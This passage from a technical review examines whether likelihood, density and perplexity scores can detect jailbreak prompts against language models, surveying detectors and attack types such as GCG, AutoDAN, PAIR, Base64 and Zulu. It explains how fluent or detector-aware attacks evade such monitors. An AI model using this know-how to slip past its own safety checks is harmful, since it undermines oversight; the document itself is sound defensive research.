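Anyone who treats a low likelihood as a sign of attack assumes that attacks have improbable representations and natural failures do not. Some limits on this assumption are mathematical and would apply even to a perfect density model. There is also a theoretical reason to expect some attacks to have representations with low likelihood.

### Overlap between the classes

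If "adversarial" refers to intent, no score can separate a curious user's seahorse question from a prankster's identical one. The loss in detector performance from such duplicates depends on how much the two classes overlap.

Let *P* be the distribution of representations for attacks and *Q* the distribution for the non-targets. A detector with a fixed threshold flags every representation in some set *A*. Its recall is *P*(*A*) and its false-positive rate is *Q*(*A*), so

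recall − false-positive rate = *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*) ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The inequality follows from the definition, so it applies equally to density scores, supervised probes and any detector that someone may yet invent, provided the detector uses only the representation.

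Suppose a developer is sorting known failures, and 40% of the attacks are copies of randomly chosen natural failures, while the other 60% are easy to separate from natural failures. The total variation distance between attacks and natural failures is then 0.6. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of natural failures also catches 1% of the copies, so its recall is at most 60.4%. Its AUROC can't exceed 0.8, because a copied attack outscores a random natural failure only half the time.

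The same copies could matter less when the task is to spot attacks among all prompts. If natural failures made up 2% of the other traffic, and a detector could separate them from the rest, it could catch every copied attack by flagging all inputs of this kind, at a false-positive rate of 2%. That would still be a lot of false alarms, but the copies would no longer limit recall.

Moving from text to representations can't reduce the overlap and may increase it, since a model can map different texts to nearly the same vector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs as out-of-distribution inputs. Its training didn't require features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in its representations, and detection by Mahalanobis distance had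 an AUROC of only 0.537.

To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, they also trained a linear classifier on labelled representations of both familiar and foreign images. Even with a very large vision model, this classifier had an AUROC below 0.95 on a difficult test set. A non-linear classifier might do somewhat better, so this result only estimates the limit. A detector can exceed the limit by using information from outside the prompt, such as the sender's earlier messages, but then it no longer measures only the likelihood of a representation.

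### Density depends on the coordinates

Even when two classes barely overlap, ranking inputs by density can put them in the wrong order, because a density is probability per unit of volume, and the volume depends on the coordinates. If an invertible function *f* maps each point *x* to new coordinates, the density becomes

*p*_new(*f*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*) / |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

This rearranges the formula used in normalizing flows. Stretching space around *x* lowers the density by spreading the same probability over more volume, and squeezing space raises the density.

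If a quantity *x* between 0 and 1 has density 2*x*, its density is 1.8 at *x* = 0.9 and 0.2 at *x* = 0.1, so the second point looks nine times less likely. If we record *x*² instead of *x*, the density is divided by the derivative, 2*x*, and becomes 1 everywhere. If we record *x*⁴, the density is divided by 4*x*³ and becomes about 0.62 at the first point and 50 at the second. The density is now 81 times higher at the second point than at the first, although we changed only how we record the quantity.

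*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that invertible maps can change densities almost without limit. For any positive density and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible map that changes only one coordinate can give every point a new density equal to its score. Requiring the data to follow a fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, doesn't make density a reliable way to find outliers. In two or more dimensions, another map can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

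Rotating or linearly rescaling the representations leaves every Mahalanobis distance the same if the developer refits the Gaussian. Only nonlinear maps can reverse the ranking, but language models apply them at every layer. A prompt could therefore score as unusual at one layer and not at another, even if both carry the same information about it. The theorem doesn't show that this happens in real models, and a learned representation may happen to suit density scoring well, but developers would need to test that experimentally for each layer.

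Text has a similar problem. Le Lan and Dinh's proof covers only continuous inputs, but they note that arbitrary choices about how to divide text into tokens also change its probability.

The ratio of a point's densities under two distributions does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because the stretching factor cancels. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking inputs by the density of attacks divided by that of non-targets gives the highest possible recall at every false-positive rate. A likelihood detector uses only the denominator, which amounts to assuming that attacks are spread evenly over the detector's coordinates.

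Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show how much this can hurt detection. Ordinary data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign data follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring points by the true density of the ordinary data flags those far from 0 on either side, although foreign points lie mostly to the right, and gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the ordinary mean far to the left fits the data very badly, but it rates points as more foreign the further right they lie, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, the highest possible for any score.

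They found the same conflict in real representations, so a better density model is not necessarily a better detector. A Gaussian model with one cluster per class fitted an image classifier's features well. When they pushed its covariance towards plain, equal variances, the fit got worse but the detection of foreign images steadily improved.

To use a ratio, the developer has to specify how attacks are distributed. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can beat chance if the outlier distribution is left entirely unspecified.

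### High density is not typicality

Intuition about density also fails in many dimensions, where samples can lie far from the densest point. Take a standard Gaussian with 4,096 coordinates, the size of the vectors in some Llama models. Each coordinate adds 1 on average to the squared distance from the mean, so the total averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. Almost every sample therefore lies in a thin shell with a radius of about 64. The densest point is the mean itself, where the squared distance is 0. This is about 45 standard deviations below the average, so in practice the distribution would never produce a sample there.

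The density is higher at the centre than in the shell, but the shell has far more volume. Information theorists call the region where most samples fall the typical set. A point *x* belongs to it if −log *p*(*x*) is close to the average value of −log *p*, which is the distribution's entropy. For a standard Gaussian with *d* dimensions, this means that the squared distance from the mean is close to *d*. A detector that flags only low densities therefore misses points that are atypical because they are too close to the mean.

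The calculation also shows which departures a distance score can detect. The table shows how well the score distinguishes between samples from the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian and samples changed in one of four ways.

| Change to the samples | Average squared distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 5 standard deviations in one direction | 4,121 | 0.58 |
| Shift of 20 standard deviations in one direction | 4,496 | above 0.99 |
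| 10% more variance in every direction | 4,506 | above 0.99 |
| 10% less variance in every direction | 3,686 | below 0.01 |

If the two groups differ by a shift of 5 standard deviations, a probe that knew the direction would separate them almost perfectly, and their total variation distance is about 0.99. But the shift adds only 25 to a squared distance that already varies by 90, so the distance score hardly separates them. The score can detect a small increase in variance if it affects every direction at once. A small decrease also changes the distance clearly, but the score then ranks the altered samples as more ordinary than the originals. Real representations are neither standard nor exactly Gaussian, and their distances usually vary more than this, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't predict any particular detector's performance.

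In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed a two-sided test that flags inputs whose average log-likelihood is too high or too low. This would catch the last case in the table. It would not catch a vector with 64 in one coordinate and 0 in all the others. No ordinary sample looks like that, but its squared distance is exactly 4,096, so its density is typical.

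### When foreign data look more likely

These problems also occur with real images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Glow averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on the photographs and 2.39 on the house numbers, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average log-likelihood of a house number was about 3,300 bits higher than that of a new CIFAR-10 photograph.

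The effect also appeared with two other types of generative model and with several other pairs of datasets. It ran in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs. Models trained on photographs never generated house numbers, even though they assigned them higher likelihood than photographs.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the direction with a standard identity. If *R* is the reference model and *F* is the distribution of foreign data, then

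average of log *r*(*x*) over *F* = −KL(*F* ‖ *R*) − *H*(*F*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much *F* differs from *R*, and *H*(*F*) is the entropy of *F*. A larger divergence lowers the likelihood, but lower entropy raises it, and simple, repetitive data have low entropy. If low entropy raises the likelihood more than the divergence lowers it, foreign data score higher than the reference data even when the reference model is perfect. House numbers are much simpler than photographs, which fits the one-sided result.

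If thousands of jailbreaks share a template, their representations may also form a tight, low-entropy cluster. If that cluster lies near the centre of ordinary representations, the attacks would have higher likelihoods than most ordinary prompts.

Researchers disagree about whether entropy fully explains why out-of-distribution inputs can get high likelihoods. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem report a rival view, that the models are badly fitted. If photographs and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of photographs would give house numbers a density of zero, so their high likelihood must be partly an error. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes how such an error can persist. A model may put a sharp spike of density along a very thin region that contains almost no probability. For example, a region that receives one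 sample in a thousand can have ten times the density of the main cloud if it is ten thousand times thinner in one direction. Training hardly penalises the spike because the region contains so little probability. The paper proposes estimating the number of dimensions in which the data vary near an input, and accepting the input only if both this number and the likelihood are high.

In a more recent remedy, *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) changes the entropy directly by adding stronger noise to inputs that are less similar to a stored bank of ordinary examples. This restores the expected order of likelihoods, even if the flow receives only meaningless noise instead of the image. That suggests the method relies much more on the comparison with the stored examples than on what the flow has learned about images.

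Most of this evidence comes from pixels, while a likelihood detector for prompts uses vectors that a network has already processed. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested flows on 47 tabular datasets and on ten sets of embeddings, the vectors that pretrained networks compute from images or text. Complete reversals were rare, with an AUROC below 0.5 on only one of the tabular datasets. The AUROC was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 embeddings, but on text it was 0.76 for one collection of news articles, 0.62 for Amazon reviews and 0.50 for film reviews, which is no better than guessing. Other detectors also did poorly on these text datasets, so Kim and colleagues don't count the results as failures of likelihood in particular, but that may not help a developer who needs a working detector.

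They attribute the rarity of reversals to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations, and prove that, under certain conditions, the possible size of a reversal grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. When they cut images from 1,024 components to 30, the AUROC for detecting house numbers against one photograph collection rose from 0.08 to 0.35. Their embeddings had 512 coordinates, while a language model's representation can have 4,096, so their results make a reversal in language models less likely but don't rule it out.

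Diffusion models don't obviously solve this problem either. Li and colleagues tried to detect images from outside the training distribution using a modern diffusion model's loss, but the method failed badly.

### Detecting attacks is about as hard as resisting them

All the limits so far apply even if the attacker ignores the detector. An attacker who knows about it can search for inputs that both fool the model and pass the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows that a detector able to withstand this search would be very hard to build.

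Tramèr considers a classifier that can reject inputs. It is robust on an input *x* at distance ε if it labels *x* correctly and, for every altered version within ε of *x*, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr shows how to turn any such robust classifier into one that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

Suppose an attacker has moved *x* to a point *x̂*, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts *x̂*, the classifier uses the label of *x̂*. If the detector rejects *x̂*, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of *x̂* for an input that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that input. The search must succeed, because *x* itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Either way, by the triangle inequality, the classifier uses the label of an accepted input within ε of *x*. Every accepted input in that range has the correct label, so the classifier is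 right.

The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, more than a lack of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. If so, a claim of robust detection deserves as much scepticism as an equally strong claim of robust classification.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors of adversarial images. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. One of the 12 was the Mahalanobis detector that Lee and colleagues published in 2018. Its results implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy under attacks for which the best existing classifier reached 59%. For another detector, the figures were 75% and 30%. The main reason was that most of the developers had shown that their detectors caught certain fixed attacks and then treated the result as if it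 covered all attacks. Stronger attacks later broke several of these detectors.

The theorem carries over to prompts only by analogy. Its proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, an original input with a correct label, and an attacker who stays within ε of that input. The number of token edits obeys the inequality, but an attacker can rewrite a request from scratch or add a thousand tokens, and a single edit can change the correct response, as when someone inserts "not". Many prompts have no single correct response. The theorem also concerns detection under deliberate evasion, not whether natural failures would look like attacks. Its warning about tests still applies to prompts. A high AUROC on a fixed collection of jailbreaks is weak evidence of how well a detector would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

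### Why optimisation tends to leave the ordinary region

The argument for using likelihood starts from the attacker's goal. If the objective of a suffix search doesn't reward ordinary representations, nothing in it stops the search from moving to unlikely ones.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. If ordinary text has a perplexity of 20, only about 20²⁰, or 10²⁶, of these are typical continuations. A search that didn't favor ordinary text would end on an ordinary suffix only if successful suffixes were overwhelmingly concentrated among ordinary ones. There may be some such concentration, because models respond to meaning, but it would have to offset a factor of 10⁷⁴.

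An unusual text can have an ordinary representation, so the argument also needs the premise that the objective controls only a few directions of the representation and leaves the rest free to drift. As the table shows, a slight increase in variance is easy to detect if it affects every direction. Kamoi and Kobayashi found something similar in an image classifier, where images altered by a simple gradient attack varied more than ordinary ones even in the low-variance directions that the Mahalanobis distance weights most heavily.

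The argument weakens when the attacker's search takes density into account. An attacker can add a penalty for unusual representations or discard candidates that a copy of the detector flags. Jailbreaks written by hand or by a language model start as fluent text and may stay fluent. An attacker can also try thousands of ordinary questions and keep one that makes the model fail, so there is no alteration to detect.

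Making an attack succeed may also move its representation towards the ordinary region. If a model refuses requests that it represents as harmful, one way to get compliance is to make the model represent the request as harmless, which moves the representation closer to those of the harmless prompts in the reference set.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate adversarial images that exploit real statistical patterns in the data from those that exploit quirks of one trained network, which they call adversarial bugs. To tell the two apart, they trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points. An altered image that also changes the copies' outputs probably uses patterns that all the networks learned, while one that barely changes them is probably a bug.

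On CIFAR-10, 64% of successful attacks had little effect on the copies when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1 part in 255. At 8 parts in 255, the share was 0.2%. Bugs were also fragile. When images were designed not to affect the copies, small random rotations, crops and similar changes restored the original label about 86% of the time. After the same changes, 95% of images from the standard attack kept the attacker's label.

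Crawford and colleagues did not measure density, so the connection to likelihood is an inference. An attack that uses real patterns may push an image's representation towards the region where another class normally lies, and a density score could then fail to flag it. An attack that exploits a bug, meaning a quirk of one network, has no such region to move towards and might more easily end up somewhere unusual. If that is right, likelihood would work best against attacks that exploit bugs, and a stronger attack would not necessarily be easier to detect. The same could hold for prompts, with a persuasive role-play closer to an attack that uses real patterns, but the experiments covered only image classifiers.

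Even if a blind search always left the ordinary region, likelihood would separate its prompts from natural failures only if those failures stayed inside the region. Some plausibly do, such as the birthday question. But in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) fitted a generative model to a classifier's features and found that errors tended to occur where the features had low probability, both on adversarial inputs and on ordinary test inputs. Because the pattern holds for both, a detector built on it is useful for predicting errors, but a low score is poor evidence that anyone intended the error.

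## Experiments with adversarial prompts

If searching for prompts that make a model fail tends to produce prompts whose representations lie outside the region ordinary prompts occupy, a density fitted to ordinary prompts should detect machine-optimized attacks and do worse on fluent ones. The detector that Kemal Derya and Berk Sunar built in *Revisiting JBShield* broadly fits this prediction. It also catches every attack that is encoded or written in Zulu, but that result may have a different explanation.

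### A detector based on the refusal direction

The detector works on Llama-3-8B. At each of three layers (18, 25 and 32), Derya and Sunar subtract the average vector of 100 harmless instructions from that of 100 harmful requests. The result is called the refusal direction because refusals in 13 chat models turned out to depend mainly on one such direction. Derya and Sunar then compute the cosine between this direction and the prompt's vector at each of its last five tokens. The cosine is near 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point opposite ways. Three layers and five positions give 15 numbers, which the authors call a fingerprint.

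Derya and Sunar use the same 200 prompts as the reference set. They fit one Gaussian to the fingerprints of the harmless prompts and another to those of the harmful prompts, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. A new prompt's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of the two. Fitting the detector requires no examples of attacks.

The test set had 100 new harmless instructions, 100 new harmful requests and 164 machine-optimized prompts. The median distance was 2.7 for both groups of plain prompts and 7.1 for the optimized prompts, and the AUROC was 0.995. Recall was 100% at a false-positive rate of 5% and 81% (133 of 164) at a rate of 1%. With 200 plain prompts, a 1% rate allows only two false alarms, so the 81% figure depends heavily on the few most unusual plain prompts in the sample.

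The optimized prompts stood out from both the plain harmless prompts and the plain harmful requests. At layer 18, their cosines were close to zero, while those of harmless prompts were positive and those of harmful requests were negative. By layer 32, the optimized prompts had moved towards the harmful group, a change that neither plain group showed.

A detector with a single Gaussian could have missed this. Suppose one cosine averages 0.2 for harmless prompts and −0.2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. An attack at 0 is four standard deviations from both group means but at the mean of all the plain prompts, so a single Gaussian fitted to all of them would give it the highest possible likelihood.

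The reference set included plain harmful requests, so the result shows that a harmful prompt is not necessarily unusual. Plain harmful requests did stand out in Llorente-Saguer's detector, which used only harmless prompts as its reference.

The experiment is a small version of the second task, spotting attacks among other prompts. It does not test the sorting of known failures, so it does not show that natural failures look usual. The 200 plain test prompts were everyday instructions and blunt requests of the kind that safety training teaches a model to refuse. None was chosen because the model had failed on it, and none was comparable to the birthday question.

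Many of the 164 optimized prompts may not have caused failures either. In the paper's main attack tests, between 41% and 53% of such prompts got a harmful answer. Only the successful prompts need to be distinguished from natural failure-inducing inputs, and Gupta and Tembey's results on prompt injections suggest that successful ones can be harder to detect.

None of the 164 prompts were used to fit the detector, but they did influence its design. Derya and Sunar designed the fingerprint after studying how these prompts differed from plain ones, and chose layer 32 partly because the difference grew there. The detection rate depended on which layers were used. At the 5% setting, layer 18 alone caught 98% of the optimized prompts and layer 25 alone caught 69%. All three layers together caught 93% when the detector used only the last token.

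The detector needed little reference data. With 20 harmless and 20 harmful prompts, it caught all 164 adversarial prompts. With 10 of each, the covariance estimate became unreliable and recall fell to 79%. In this comparison, Derya and Sunar set each threshold so that it flagged 5% of the test prompts themselves. The 5% is therefore a setting, and it doesn't show how well a threshold fixed in advance would work on new prompts. They ran all the experiments on one model.

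### Detection by type of attack

Derya and Sunar then ran the detector, without refitting it, on 50 prompts from each of nine standard types of attack. They compared it with JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses Llama's representations. JBShield learns from 30 labelled examples of each attack type and is given the type to detect.

| Attack type | Fingerprint detector, no attack examples | JBShield, 30 examples of the type |
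|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Base64 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Puzzler | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DrAttack | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| SAA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IJP | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GCG (standard optimized suffixes) | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| PAIR | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The two lowest results are for PAIR and AutoDAN, whose prompts read as ordinary language. Each type has only 50 prompts, so the detection rates are imprecise. The result for PAIR, 29 out of 50, is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 71%, and the range for AutoDAN is about 58% to 83%. These ranges overlap, so it is unclear which of the two is harder to detect, but both are clearly harder than the types with perfect scores, whose true rates are probably above 92%.

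The detector missed 12% of the standard optimized suffixes, although such gibberish should be the easiest input for a likelihood detector to catch. It missed none of the 164 optimized prompts that had guided its design. The fingerprint may suit one family of optimized prompts better than another, and the detection rate of 0.88 is therefore a better guide than the 1.00 to how the detector would do on a new family.

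The perfect scores on Zulu and Base64 are the least informative in the table, because none of the harmless test prompts were in Zulu or Base64. They all came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The detector may only be recognizing the language or the encoding, and Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, has many innocent uses. The refusal direction came from ordinary requests, so a prompt that the model handles poorly might well have a cosine near zero whatever its content. A harmless question in Zulu would then fall in the same gap as the attacks.

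An easy test would be to translate 50 of the Alpaca instructions into Zulu, encode another 50 in Base64, and count how many the detector flags. If it flagged nearly all of them, the perfect scores would not be evidence that it detects attacks. It would also mistake natural failures for attacks, such as a wrong answer to a harmless question in Zulu. DrAttack and Puzzler need a similar check, using harmless prompts in each attack's format.

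Derya and Sunar say the score on PAIR is low because naturalistic prompts have representations close to those of harmless ones, which they call a fundamental challenge for any representation-level detector. Their comparison doesn't quite support this. JBShield used representations from the same model and caught 77% of the PAIR prompts and 97% of the AutoDAN prompts. Its labelled examples gave it a large advantage, but they could not have helped unless the representations of attacks and harmless prompts differed consistently. The 15 cosines leave out most of each vector, so they show only that many fluent attacks look ordinary along the refusal direction.

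### Attacks a detector has not seen

Density scores need no examples of attacks, which matters most when the attack is of a new type. Yang and colleagues show that a classifier trained on labels can do badly on such attacks. In their test, LlamaGuard, a language model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, caught 72% of 100 blunt unsafe requests. When they put the same requests into attack formats, it caught 50% in a template format, 20% in a code-based format and 12% in Base64.

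Their own detector scores density, but only after training on attacks. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on safe and unsafe requests, and used 17,176 jailbreaks to push attacks away from ordinary inputs in its representation space. The detector caught 95.5% of 1,050 attacks of ten types, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. The other 954 test prompts were plain requests, about two-thirds of them unsafe, so this test also counted plainly worded harmful requests as ordinary.

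These figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 33 of the plain requests, or 3.5%. The threshold was the 99th percentile of the training prompts' scores, for an intended false-positive rate of about 1%, but a threshold computed from the training prompts tends to be too low.

Yang and colleagues treat the ten types as unseen, but the test measures transfer only to the extent that those types were missing from the 17,176 jailbreaks, a public collection assembled for other research. The test also has the same gap as Derya and Sunar's, because it includes Zulu and Base64 prompts but measures false positives only on plain natural-language requests. Every prompt in the main training set was shorter than 100 characters, so a long role-play template could look unusual just because of its length.

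A classifier can learn to detect a new type of attack from a few examples. Yang and colleagues updated their guard and LlamaGuard with one flagged attack at a time. Across the ten types, their guard needed a median of two updates to reach the best detection rate, and the larger version of LlamaGuard needed four. Base64 and Zulu took longer. A density score with mediocre recall could therefore still be useful, because it can find the first few examples of a new attack, and a classifier trained on them can detect others.

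*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, by Kadali and Papalexakis, relies on labels throughout. They compressed the representations of benign and jailbreak prompts into 20 factors and trained a classifier on these factors, separately for each layer of eight models. The classifiers separated the two kinds of prompt well from the early layers on. But the study did not test unseen types of attack. The 200 held-out test prompts came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks, nearly all of which were role-play or instructions to ignore the rules. Neither the training set nor the test set included optimized attacks.

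They found that the average size of the hidden vectors was broadly similar for benign and jailbreak prompts, with small differences confined to particular layers and positions. They conclude that a jailbreak does not disrupt the model's activity as a whole. A trained classifier can detect a small, consistent shift that a distance score would miss because of noise, so the high scores they report are compatible with jailbreaks that have ordinary likelihoods.

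Liu and colleagues report a result closer to a direct failure of prompt-based scoring. Their contrastive score compares a representation's distances to those of plain harmless and plain harmful instructions. It uses attacks only to choose which layers to monitor, and those attacks share no prompts or templates with the test set. At the end of the prompt, before the model generated any text, the representations of attacks often overlapped with those of harmless prompts. As the model generated its answer, the attack representations moved towards the harmful ones. This shift came almost immediately in Vicuna-7B, but only after more than 37 tokens on average in Llama-2-7B.

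This seems to conflict with Derya and Sunar's finding that attacks stand out in the prompt itself. The choice of features may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues keep only the 64 directions in which the vectors vary most, and Kamoi and Kobayashi's work on image classifiers suggests that unusual inputs can stand out mainly in the other directions. A contrastive score also can't flag a prompt for being far from both the harmless and the harmful prompts, as the fingerprint detector does. The overlap therefore shows only that attacks can look harmless on the harmless-to-harmful scale, not that their representations are likely.

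They tested 12 types of attack on four models and report an average defence rate of 95%. This rate is the share of attacks that produced no fully harmful answer, not recall, so it includes attacks the model would have refused anyway. For example, one type succeeded only 1% of the time on Llama-2-7B with no defence. The rate also depends on a second stage, in which a language model checks whether the partial answer should be stopped. Without this check, the distance score raised the false-positive rate on benign prompts by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the full system.

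None of these studies establishes that a detector responds to the attacker's aim, and Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) give a reason to doubt that one does in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They used a program to produce garbled counterparts of ordinary prompts, such as a request to construct a web address for a book site. Each counterpart leads the model to respond in a similar way to the original. Most of these machine-optimized prompts have no harmful purpose, but simple classifiers trained on labelled pairs still told them apart from the ordinary prompts with high accuracy, using only a few of the model's activations at the last token.

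The same kind of classifier did little better than chance at separating ordinary prompts from other ordinary prompts and, more surprisingly, from randomly generated ones. If this result holds up, the classifier is responding to something more specific than a lack of grammar. Optimized prompts do have a recognizable vocabulary, with more tokens that are rare in the training data. But when Melamed and colleagues switched off the activations that best distinguished optimized prompts, the model's output usually changed no more for optimized prompts than for ordinary ones. Those activations may therefore have little to do with how optimized prompts work.

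A detector that succeeds on optimized attacks may have learned to recognize optimization. That is enough if "adversarial" means that a program searched for the prompt, but if it means that someone intended harm, the detector would wrongly flag harmless optimized prompts and miss attacks that people wrote in plain English.

All the recall figures above also apply only to attackers who ignore the detector. An attacker who knows about it can sometimes get past it.

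### Perplexity and entropy

Text likelihood takes less compute than representation likelihood and works well against the crudest attacks, but even there the result depends on how it is averaged. Suppose a request of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 20, so the average negative log-probability per token is about 3. An attacker adds 20 tokens of garbage that average 9. The average over the whole prompt rises only to 4, a perplexity of about 55, which an ordinary prompt in a less common language could easily reach. Windowed perplexity is the highest perplexity of any short stretch of the prompt, and a window that lies entirely within the garbage has a perplexity of about 8,100.

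Fluent attacks have no such stretch. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested what can still be detected without one. They collected 1,012 attacks of five types, all of which add an optimized suffix to a harmful request. Three of the types are designed to read fluently. For each of six chat models, they drew 1,012 ordinary prompts from a multilingual set of questions and a set of varied instructions, matching their perplexity distribution to that of the three fluent types.

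Whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51. This was inevitable because the two groups were matched on perplexity, and it doesn't mean that perplexity would do this badly on ordinary traffic. The more informative finding is that the two public collections contained enough ordinary prompts with the same perplexities as fluent attacks to fill the benchmark for every model.

Windowed perplexity did better, with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.91 using the best window size for each model. The best size ranged from 1 to 15 tokens, and a developer would have to choose it in advance, without knowing how long the suspicious stretch will be.

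The paper's own method uses entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token before it reads that token, whereas perplexity depends on which token actually comes. After "Happy birthday to", the model is almost sure of the next word, so entropy is low. If the next word is "lathe", it adds a lot to the perplexity but doesn't change the entropy at that position. Entropy is computed from the model's final representation at each position. It summarizes that representation in one number but doesn't measure how likely the representation is.

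Alshaalan and Rodrigues look for a lasting rise. They take the typical entropy and its spread from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before every conversation. They express the entropy at each user token as a number of spreads above or below the typical value, *Z*ₜ, and keep a running total that never falls below zero:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ)

Suppose the first four tokens of a message have values of −0.5, 0.4, −0.6 and 0.2, and the next four, where a suffix begins, have 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.9. The running total, which cannot fall below zero, is 0, 0.4, 0, 0.2, 1.2, 2.0, 3.2, 4.1. With a threshold of 3, the alarm sounds at the seventh token, although no single token was very unusual. After an isolated spike, ordinary tokens would bring the total back down.

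This method's AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. It clearly outperformed the best window on Llama-2-7B (0.88 versus 0.77) but did worse on Vicuna-7B (0.82 versus 0.85). It was also better at locating the adversarial suffix. On Llama-2-7B, about 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks in which it raised the alarm only inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed methods.

Most of the improvement came from the running total rather than from entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues accumulated each token's negative log-probability in the same way, the AUROC on Llama-2-7B was 0.92, higher than with entropy. Fluent suffixes are therefore detectable from the likelihood of the text. They contain a long run of slightly improbable tokens, which averaging over the whole prompt hides.

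The trace is too weak to show whether an individual prompt is adversarial. In a related test on Llama-2-7B with three types of attack, the threshold that best balanced precision and recall caught 84% of the attacks but also flagged 29% of the ordinary prompts. When ordinary prompts had about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, the windowed method flagged 99% of these ordinary prompts and the entropy method flagged 18%.

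The entropy method has no training stage, so a new type of attack can only make its threshold less suitable. Alshaalan and Rodrigues checked this by setting the threshold without one type of attack and then testing on that type. The average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.81 in the main test to 0.47 for entropy and from 0.77 to 0.48 for the best window, so entropy lost its advantage. Part of the drop occurred because each type supplies only 100 to 312 attacks against 1,012 ordinary prompts, which lowers precision even if the threshold transfers well.

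The method also relies on a point where the ordinary request ends and the suffix begins. A PAIR prompt may have no such point because it reads naturally throughout. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested only suffix attacks, leaving attacks at the start of a prompt and indirect prompt injections to future work.

### Low perplexity as a definition of "natural"

Open Philanthropy suggested low perplexity as one way to identify natural bad inputs. In the benchmark, fluent attacks would fall below any perplexity cutoff about as often as matched ordinary prompts, and those that did would count as natural. Yet these attacks are adversarial in both process and intent, because a program searched for them in order to make a model misbehave.

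A strict cutoff might still work if most real prompts have much lower perplexity than fluent attacks do. The benchmark doesn't test this, because its ordinary prompts were selected to match the attacks' perplexity. A strict cutoff would also exclude questions in less common languages, technical text and careless typing, and models may well fail more often on such prompts than on smooth English. A collection of natural failures filtered this way would miss some of the failures that matter most to users.

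Open Philanthropy also preferred inputs that contain no instructions to do harm. Every attack in the benchmark includes a harmful request, so a content filter could exclude even the fluent attacks that a perplexity filter misses. It would not exclude a fluent prompt that someone had optimized to produce a wrong answer to a harmless question.

It is still unclear whether representation likelihood would detect fluent attacks better than perplexity does. Derya and Sunar's detector caught 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts, so some fluent attacks have unusual representations. But they did not report the perplexity of those prompts, and their results can't be matched with those of Alshaalan and Rodrigues by attack name, because the two papers use "AutoDAN" for different attacks.

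Yang and colleagues compared the likelihood of representations with the likelihood of text on the same prompts. Mahalanobis distance between representations balanced precision and recall better than the ratio of the input's probability under their model to its probability under a background model. But most of their attacks were templates, ciphers and code, which are also unusual as text. A fairer test would use fluent attacks and ordinary prompts with matched perplexities, as in the entropy benchmark, and score their representations against a reference set that includes other languages and encodings.

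## Experiments with natural failures

The attack detectors only had to separate adversarial prompts from ordinary ones. To sort known failures into adversarial and natural ones, a detector must also score natural failures like ordinary prompts. Most researchers who have measured how natural failures score wanted to detect errors, so a detector they considered poor because it missed errors may be suitable for sorting.

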